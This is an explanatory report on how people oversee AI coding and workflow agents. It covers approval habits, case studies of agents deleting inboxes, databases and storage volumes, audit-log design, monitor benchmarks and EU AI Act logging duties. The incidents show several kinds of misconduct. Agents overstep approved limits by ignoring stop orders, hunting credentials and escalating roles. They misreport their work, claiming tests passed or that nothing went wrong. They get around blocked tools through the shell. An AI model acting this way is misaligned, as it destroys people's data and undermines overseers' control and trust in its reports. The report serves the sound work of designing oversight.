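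Many developers would like the agent to stop and check in, most often before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%) or when the instructions are ambiguous (57%). Among those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked, 59% wanted it to check in when it departed from the original plan, compared with 34% of the others. Agents rarely stop on their own. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

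People commonly check the result, but often in a hurry. One interviewee with three hours to deliver said he would read none of the code, test it, and ship it if it worked. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. People who want to review an agent's work later may also lack a record of it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% wanted lasting records or audit logs, while only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they log or audit what their agents do.

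Most of these figures describe software developers who volunteered and rated their own behavior. The 17 participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 12 of them from one company, also delegated fairly small tasks, so they didn't have to watch the agent and could check its result more easily. An accounts manager with a long migration and no programming experience would have to watch the agent and would find the result harder to check. Reliance on small tasks probably limits much of this research.

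### Approval steps in published workflows

The workflows people build also show how they use approval. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined 6,003 public templates that included a language model, all made for the workflow tool n8n. A program traced each path from a model to an outside action, such as sending an email or updating a database, and checked whether a person had to approve something along the way.

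| Path from model output to outside action | Workflows | Share |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Through a person's approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| Through automatic checks or branches | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Direct | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path to an outside action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

The last two groups contain 1,735 workflows in which the program found no outside action for a person to approve. Without them, the share with a human approval step rises to 167 of 4,268, or 3.9%. Even that share may be too high, because a workflow needed only one path with an approval step to be placed in the first group. The replay test of n8n workflows also showed that having an approval step doesn't guarantee that a refusal has any effect.

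In other respects, the count may understate human control. One template sorts incoming email and saves the model's replies as drafts. It needs no approval step because a person decides whether to send each draft. Many templates are demonstrations, and a company may add an approval step before using one. Tang and colleagues studied only the design files, so their study doesn't show how people run the workflows.

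Most of these workflows are also fixed in advance, so the person who builds one can decide before the first run which actions need no approval. The low share for n8n is therefore weak evidence of how often people approve the actions of agents that write their own workflows.

One of the templates handles almost the same problem as the invoice migration. It reads invoices that users upload to Slack, looks for duplicates and compares each new invoice with the existing records. If a case is ambiguous, it sends a message and waits for a person to mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or to archive it. The accounts manager could have made that decision if her agent's plan had included the same branch.

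## Incidents in which agents acted outside what was approved

A user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The case comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to people's files.

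### A study of 290 reports

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are issues people filed on GitHub, where developers share code and track bugs. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. They cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

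Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated damage. The researchers first read 100 reports to define a set of labels. They then had an agent label all the reports, reviewed its output by hand and refined the definitions. The table shows the causes they found, and one report can have several.

| Where the failure lay | What went wrong | Reports | Example |
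| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Model | Wrong action | 130 | The user asked the agent to archive files, and it deleted them |
| Model | Instruction not followed | 56 | The agent acknowledged a rule, then skipped it |
| Model | Hidden instructions from an attacker | 21 | A web page told the agent to leak a password |
| Harness | Failed safeguard | 147 | The harness blocked its own delete tool, so the agent used a shell command |
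| Harness | Policy too rigid for the task | 130 | The Cursor user had to turn off all delete protection to remove duplicates |
| User | Automatic approval | 80 | The user switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them |
| User | Prompt that didn't show the effect | 31 | "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains |

User review was a factor in 105 reports (36%). The two user rows add up to 111, so at least six reports involved both problems. In the other 185, the user may never have had anything to approve, because Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let an agent change any file in the project folder without asking.

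One of the study's examples shows how an unclear approval prompt can lead to automatic approval. A user asks Codex to replace a word in a file outside the project. The approval prompt shows a dense line of code that checks for the file, edits it and searches the result. It also includes an option to skip future approval for "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. If the user chooses that option, Codex can later use the command to edit other files without approval.

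In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Most users (83%, where known) noticed the harm immediately, but 40% of cases with a known outcome still involved at least some permanent loss. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse.

### The inbox deletion

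In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her main email account. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it in chat to suggest what it would archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." She had therefore approved only reading and suggesting. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 messages from her main one.

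Yue noticed the deletions while they were happening. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she orders the agent to stop, but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was working. Her orders were further messages to the model, and nothing forced it to act on them.

LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during "compaction", when the harness condensed the conversation. Dataconomy likewise attributes the failure to a process, triggered by the larger inbox, that removed her restriction. If so, the weeks of testing were weak evidence that the restriction would hold, because the test inbox was probably too small to cause much compaction.

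Some of the messages were only archived, which is easy to reverse, but it is unclear how many of the deleted ones Yue recovered. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent apologized and promised that it wouldn't happen again. That promise is also just text, and it protects the inbox only if the harness retains it and the model follows it. The account comes mainly from Yue's own posts and screenshots.

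### The Replit database

Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, spent part of July 2025 building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the program. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database.

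Lemkin gave the agent its restrictions as instructions in a conversation, while it still had working access to the database. If the agent had asked for approval before the deletion, he would have had a chance to stop it, but by his account he learned of it afterwards.

He then asked the agent what had happened. SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which it wrote that it had "panicked" and had disregarded a directive to show all proposed changes before making them. Such confessions may be unreliable, because a model that is asked why it did something writes a plausible answer, which may have little to do with what produced the action. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data.

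The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes, and it treats parts of Lemkin's account as unresolved. However, the documentation referred to the "development environment", so a user who had just lost a live database might reasonably have doubted that the rollback applied.

Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. With separate databases, an agent that ignores a freeze damages a test copy instead of the live data. The planning mode lets a user discuss changes without relying on the agent not to make them.

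### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had Cursor working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. By Crane's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a credential, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command, which deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the live database.

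Crane had approved the staging task, but the agent clearly exceeded it. By the agent's own account, nobody had asked it to delete anything. The project also had written safety rules, and the one the agent later quoted forbids destructive commands to *git*, the software that tracks versions of code. A request to Railway isn't a git command, so on a very literal reading the agent didn't break that rule.

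The company in the invoice migration had given its agent a login with delete rights, but Crane says he didn't know that the credential he had created to manage web addresses could delete anything. He argues that Railway's credentials couldn't be limited to particular uses. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disputes this. He says that credentials limited to one project or environment already existed, but that Crane's covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

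Railway asked for no confirmation before deleting the volume. Crane doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so it is hard to tell whether a person could have stopped the agent at that stage. He cites the safeguards Cursor promised against destructive actions, which didn't prevent the deletion.

Crane's post presents the most recent data as lost, because the latest backup he could use was three months old. The data was recovered within about a day. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that both sides confirm a full recovery, which took Railway about 30 minutes once its chief executive had reached Crane. Railway had kept separate disaster backups. Before the recovery, customers arrived to pick up cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

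Railway's dashboard already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the programming interface the agent used carried them out immediately. The company knew about the difference. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told another customer, who had asked for a restore point from before the evening of 13 April, that deletions through the programming interface were immediate and permanent. A week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the 48-hour delay for both the dashboard and the programming interface.

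### A website migration

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, planned to move another of his websites to Amazon's cloud. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he wrote as alexeyondata, lists the plan's four steps: move the existing site, move its domain settings, deploy the new version on a subdomain, and switch over once everything worked. None of these steps involved deleting the course platform.

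Claude Code advised against having the two sites share infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware, but Grigorev thought a separate setup wasn't worth the trouble or cost. He managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy servers, networks and databases from a written description. A setup mistake on a new laptop then caused the tools to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent erased the live system when it should have removed only duplicates. About two and a half years of records were lost, as were the snapshots that would have restored them.

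Terraform has a built-in approval step. The command "terraform plan" lists the proposed changes, and "terraform apply" carries them out. Readers in the discussion thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026) quoted a passage in which Grigorev wrote that he let Claude Code run both commands "instead of going through the plan manually". One commenter objected that the point of having two steps is to check the plan before applying it.

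This makes it debatable whether the agent acted outside its approval. Grigorev hadn't agreed to lose the platform, but he had handed the agent the decision that would have protected it. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* describes a chain of small decisions that each sounded reasonable. Grigorev eventually got the database back and, as his title says, now pays 10% more for Amazon's cloud. The account of how it happened is his own.

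### Incidents at Amazon and Meta

Amazon and the *Financial Times* give different accounts of an outage in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption was limited to one cost-tracking service in one region and led to no customer inquiries.

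Both accounts could be true, because access controls determine what an agent can delete, but the agent still has to choose to delete it. Amazon's statement doesn't address whether Kiro deleted the environment. According to The Decoder, Amazon said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. The *Financial Times* reported that the agent had the engineer's permissions and that the change didn't need the second person's approval that would normally be required. It is unclear whether anyone saw an authorization prompt for the deletion. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

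The newspaper also described a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon said it was entirely false that this outage affected the cloud division, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company.

An engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question from an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The Information reported this in March 2026, based on internal messages and an incident report. The episode exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who weren't authorized to see it. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". If the agent had left its answer as a draft, the engineer could have reviewed it before posting it.

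### Near misses inside Anthropic

Press reports rarely cover actions that a safeguard stopped. Anthropic describes three from its own use of Claude Code, all of which its automated reviewer blocked:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
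- An employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent reached for a role with full control of the cloud account.

Anthropic says that in each case the agent then found a safer way or consulted the user. The failed upload resembles the PocketOS case because both agents met an obstacle and looked for a way around it that nobody had approved.

The examples make it credible that the reviewer sometimes prevents serious harm, but they are less useful for judging how often, because Anthropic picked them and lists no internal case in which the reviewer failed. In a two-week exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, which planted synthetic attacks in records of coding work, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so these figures don't measure the miss rate in real use.

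At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked action. Some of those blocks probably prevented damage, but others must have stopped harmless work, so the number of blocks shouldn't be treated as a count of near misses.

### Instructions and enforced checks

Yue told her agent to wait for confirmation, but that instruction was only text in the model's input. The harness could also have enforced the wait in code, by holding every delete request until she pressed a button. The two arrangements look alike as long as the agent follows the instruction, but only the code would still block a deletion if it didn't. Yan uses the inbox case to make this point, and Crane writes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

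An agent can fail to follow an instruction because the model ignores it or because the harness dropped it while condensing a long session. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports of the first kind and 28 of the second. A better model may ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow those the harness has dropped.

An enforced check was possible in each of these cases, at some cost in convenience.

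| Case | How the person set the limit | A check that software could enforce | What it would cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Inbox | Chat instruction | A login that can read mail but not delete it | Yue deletes the messages herself |
| Replit | Chat instruction and a declared freeze | Read-only access to the live database | No urgent repairs by the agent |
| PocketOS | Staging task and written rules | A credential that can only manage web addresses | A separate credential for each purpose |
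| Course platform | A migration plan | A person has to run "terraform apply" | Someone reads every list of changes |
| Meta forum | A request for analysis | Posts stay drafts until the engineer releases them | One more step for each answer |
| Invoices | A three-step plan | No delete rights in the old system | The migration stops until the manager rules on duplicates |

A check on one way of doing something does not stop an agent from doing it another way. In 77 of the 290 reports, the agent could get around a limit on the harness's own tools by using the shell, for example by reading a forbidden file with an ordinary system command. Another 52 involved filters that checked only a command's wording, so a block on "rm", the usual delete command, would miss a Python script that deletes files. Railway's 48-hour delay had the same gap, because it covered people using the dashboard but not programs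 using the API.

The code behind a check can also be faulty, as the staged tests of resumed approvals showed. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode.

Zhong and colleagues propose enforcing limits on files directly, whatever command the agent uses. Their system, YoloFS, holds all of the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and the agent can't accept them itself. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can undo the changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. In a test of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the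 agent like part of the task, and only the user's final review could have caught them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it (99%) and interrupted the user less.

That final review has the weaknesses of any other approval, and YoloFS covers only files on the user's own machine, so it couldn't have held back the deletion of a volume at Railway. A deletion delay like the one Railway adopted is cruder, but it works even if nobody was paying attention beforehand, as long as someone notices within 48 hours. Most users in the 290 reports noticed the harm at once, so a delay would probably have saved a lot of data, though it doesn't help when a password leaks.

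### Why these reports give no failure rate

Incident reports rarely include an unapproved step that turned out well or a deletion that the user refused. Widely known cases are an even narrower selection. Fortune (2026) called Yue the most talked about person at Meta for a day, largely because her job is to keep AI systems under control. An unknown user who lost 200 emails might have got no attention. Later in 2026, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covered an alleged loss of 48,000 files, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* covered a television series whose finished edit an agent reportedly wiped.

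The 290 reports can't show which product is safest without a count of all runs. Claude Code has 97 reports and GitHub's Copilot has 28, but the difference could come from the number of users, the kind of work they do or how readily they file public complaints.

The same problem affects the 80 reports that involved automatic approval, which make up 28% of the total. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts off. If that share held for all the products, and if such sessions were otherwise like the rest, automatic approval would appear in about a quarter of the reports even if it made no difference to the risk. Neither condition is likely to hold, so the 28% doesn't show whether switching off the prompts increases the risk.

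The companies that run these harnesses could get closer to a rate, because they can count sessions and see which permissions were in force, but they would still have to find the harm. In the 290 reports, the affected user noticed the damage only later in 10% of the cases where this is known, and never noticed it in another 8%.

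## Studies of logs read after the run

If nobody notices damage while an agent is working, the audit log may be the only way to find out what happened. A reader can use it to see who approved what, repair the damage and change the rules for the next run. The log is useful for this only if the harness recorded the relevant information and someone can find the error in it.

### What a log has to contain

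Suppose the harness in the invoice migration had asked the accounts manager before deleting the duplicates, and she had said yes. The log might contain this entry:

`14:32:11  delete_invoices  count=212  approved_by=accounts_manager  status=success`

The entry records her approval but not what she saw before giving it. It would be identical whether her screen listed the supplier, date and amount of all 212 invoices or showed only the question "Remove duplicates before import?" She could have spotted the supplier who delivered twice in one day only if she had the list. If she saw only the question, it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the lost bill.

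The table sets out what a more useful log would hold.

| Part of the record | In the invoice migration | What a reader can work out |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Every version of the plan, with times | Version 1 has three steps, and version 2 adds "remove duplicates" | Which steps existed when the manager approved the plan |
| Who or what gave each approval, and for what | The manager for version 1, and a person, a rule or an automated reviewer for the deletion | Whether a person decided at all |
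| The evidence on the approver's screen | The question, and the list of invoices if there was one | Whether she could have noticed the mistake |
| Exact arguments of each tool call | The database command and the 212 invoice numbers | Which records the agent selected |
| Effects | The contents of the deleted records | What to restore |
| Subagents started | The instructions, permissions and results of a subagent that matched invoices | Where the wrong idea of a duplicate came from |

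Even the first row is hard to fill in, because an agent may have more than one plan at a time. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 535 coding sessions in which the agent had written both a task list and plans in prose. The two overlapped only weakly (0.275 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). The task list usually described the work in the user's terms, while the prose described the next few steps in the code. A log should therefore identify which text the user approved.

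### Why the agent's own report can't replace the log

Many users read the agent's closing message instead of the log because the message is much shorter. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the agent typically took 59 actions and made four claims about them. On average, the closing message referred to 9.4% of the actions. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the message alone scored 0.20 out of 1.

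A claim that nothing in the log supports is a more serious problem than an omission, since every summary leaves things out. In one session, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but it had only searched the test files, not run them. In another, it reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no command that did this. Both examples come from a sample used to check the method, so they don't show how common such claims are.

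A sparse message is also a weak sign that the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where that happened, the share of actions left out of the messages was only about 1.6 percentage points higher.

### People looking for errors in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people find errors in a trace, here a list of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. Each of its three studies used Magentic-UI and involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

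The first study used the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks from Magentic-UI's user study, and apparently the same sessions. Among the attempts that finished, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve aquarium price comparisons. In six of the price comparisons, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items in the cart when there were two, and the participant believed the trace. A harness that recorded the cart's contents directly would have avoided that error.

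The second study compared three summaries of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants identified it as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between summaries, so these percentages are weak evidence for choosing one summary over another.

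Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the invoice migration would look reasonable too, because removing duplicates before an import is a sensible step. The mistake is in what the agent counted as a duplicate, which a box labelled "remove duplicates" doesn't show.

For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the trace, so that clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the results were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

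| | Ordinary trace | Trace with linked checklist |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong results that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught one | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence (1–7) when they accepted a wrong result | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average confidence (1–7) when they accepted a correct result | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People found errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't find more of them. The two extra correct judgements were both acceptances of correct results that participants had rejected with the ordinary trace.

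The checklist's effect on confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a correct one, so their doubts were a useful reason to check again. With the checklist, that difference disappeared. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed. They had prepared the marks by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so participants saw a check mark even when the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement.

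With so few participants, the size of these effects is very uncertain. The rise in confidence about wrong results was 0.85 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 1.88. The interval for the time saved on caught errors includes zero. Participants could also use the web, and many redid the task themselves, which few people would do for every task at work. This may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

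Looking up a known fact is easier to speed up than finding an unknown error. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people took an average of 90 seconds to answer prepared questions about long agent runs with a new interface, and 145 seconds with an existing dashboard. They knew what they were looking for, but the accounts manager wouldn't know to look for a supplier with two deliveries on one day.

### Evidence that nobody acted on

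The log often already contains the information needed to catch an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, information contradicting the error appeared before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it, so agents ignored a contradiction in about 63% of all failed runs. A person reading the log might do better, but would have to recognize the contradiction without already knowing that the run had failed.

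The most obvious failure in a log may also not be where the trouble started. In 44 of the runs, a check failed to catch an earlier problem. That problem began with a wrong decision in 16 runs, an invented fact in 16, a garbled handover between agents in six, a misread observation in four and a faulty brief in two. In the invoice case, the agent lost bills because it used the wrong definition of a duplicate, and the final check of the totals missed the loss. A better check would help next time, but it would not correct the definition.

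A correct result can also make errors easier to miss. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent that found the right essay title but wrongly claimed to have verified every condition independently. Many of the models that reviewed the trace reported no error, apparently because the answer was right. This is one case, but people in the second trace study similarly accepted answers because the process looked reasonable.

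### Monitors for choices the user never saw

A model can read the log first and pick out the parts that a person should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether such monitors can find important choices that an agent made without consulting the user, and point to the evidence. Their benchmark has three parts, with 100 examples each:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers removed 484 requirements from the documents describing software projects but left the code unchanged. The monitor has to find the behaviour that the document no longer specifies, as if an agent had filled the gaps by itself.
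- In SilentSwap, they made 500 changes that contradict the document but pass the project's existing tests. For example, a program that should count only exact answers also accepts answers with a similar meaning.
- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. The monitor sees only what came before the objection.

FeedbackTrace is the study closest to reading an audit log. Given the plain record, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34–55% of sessions. Sun and colleagues then organized the record with software that groups each request with the actions and responses that followed, separates current work from earlier work, and keeps links to the original entries. Every model did better with the organized record, and the range rose to 37–61%.

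The models did worse on longer records. The average score for three of them fell from 67% on the shortest third of the sessions to 42% on the longest third. Organizing the record raised the average on the longest third to 53%. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than these and would probably score higher.

A monitor may also direct the user to the right place but misdescribe what happened there. On SilentSwap, organizing the code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed lines from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining the change stayed at 0.60.

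FeedbackTrace includes only decisions that a user noticed and objected to, so it can't measure how well monitors do when users would otherwise notice nothing. Those are the cases where users most need a monitor.

The researchers also connected their method to Codex and tried it on five research tasks. Codex told the user about the main problem in all five tasks with the monitor and in none without it. In one task, a test of the connection to an outside service had passed using a stored response, although the agent had never contacted the service. The researchers present these tasks as illustrations, so five out of five isn't an estimate of the success rate.

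In the invoice migration, a good monitor would report that the agent had treated all invoices with the same supplier, date and amount as duplicates, and that nobody had confirmed this rule. The manager could then quickly confirm or reject it.

### Changes that a list of tool calls misses

Some failures happen when the harness moves information from one place to another, without any unusual tool call. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) calls these movements state transfers and proposes that the harness record each one. It distinguishes eight kinds, including shortening the conversation, saving something to long-term memory, returning to an earlier state and handing work to a subagent.

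In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries used to shorten long conversations kept an average of only 17% of the user's restrictions, but storing the restrictions separately preserved most of them. A log that listed the restrictions before and after each summary could show whether summarizing caused the agent in the inbox case to lose the instruction to wait for approval.

Rolling back to an earlier state can leave things behind. The harness may restore the files while the server that runs the model keeps a cache of already processed text. In another cited study, leftovers from a cancelled attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the cancelled text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Someone who read only the tool calls would have seen the changed decision but not its cause.

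A rollback can also make a used approval look unused. Suppose the manager approves the deletions, the run crashes halfway, and the harness returns to the point just after she approved them. The agent might then apply the same approval to a new list of invoices. The harness therefore needs to count how often it has used each approval and store the count where a rollback won't reset it.

In the proposed format, each record contains the time, who or what acted, the approval and how many times it has been used, the sources of the information, and any checks. It also contains a hash of the previous record, which makes later changes to the log detectable. But the format has no specific field for what the approver saw. The ledger in *Guarded Commits* stores that evidence, so a harness could combine the two designs.

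Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 scripted runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault.

| What the log contains | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Standard events from a common tracing format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| State transfers, with fixed checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
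| State transfers, with model-based checks as well | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The test used the kinds of faults that the records were designed to capture, so the high scores don't predict how the system would do on real work. The test does show how much the system depends on the fields that link each piece of information to its source. When the researchers removed those fields, the share of faulty runs traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

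Text takes little storage. The records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would need about half a megabyte, plus space for the full texts the records point to. Screenshots can take gigabytes. A detailed log also accumulates personal data that someone has to protect and eventually delete.

### What a log can do that approval can't

A log can record everything the agent did, including steps nobody foresaw and calls that a standing rule allowed without a prompt. In the invoice case, the log would show that the manager approved three steps and the agent carried out four, but the invoices would already be gone by the time anyone read it.

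The log's usefulness therefore depends on how long the damage can be undone. A deletion delay like Railway's gives the reader time to save the data, but if the agent has emailed confidential records to an outsider, the reader can only find out what was in them and whom to warn.

The length of a log also limits its use. At ten seconds per entry, a typical coding session of 59 actions would take about ten minutes to read, and the 615 calls in the earlier audit example would take more than an hour and a half. Most entries are routine. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only about one in 310 actions (1,148 of 355,942) matched a pattern for irreversible commands.

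A search can find such commands in seconds, and the 212 deletions just as easily, but it wouldn't identify the few that removed a real bill, because those entries look like all the others. To identify them, the manager would need the suppliers' delivery notes, which may not be in the log. Better presentation can help when the relevant facts are in the record. In the Cumulative Consent Ledger experiment, for example, a composed statement seemed to work somewhat better than a chronological log.

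### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, but neither requirement applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed both until 2 December 2027 for systems with the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of the first group, and medical devices as an example of the second.

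An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that only moves invoices between accounting systems probably wouldn't. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

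The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release and during use. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a database, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

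*Article 14*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

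Article 12 doesn't expressly require a record of what an overseer saw before approving an action. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are still insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. A provider could read the law more narrowly, because the article mentions the people involved only for biometric identification and so leaves the matter open for other systems. On that reading, an entry like the one for the 212 deletions, which records a name and a yes, might be enough.
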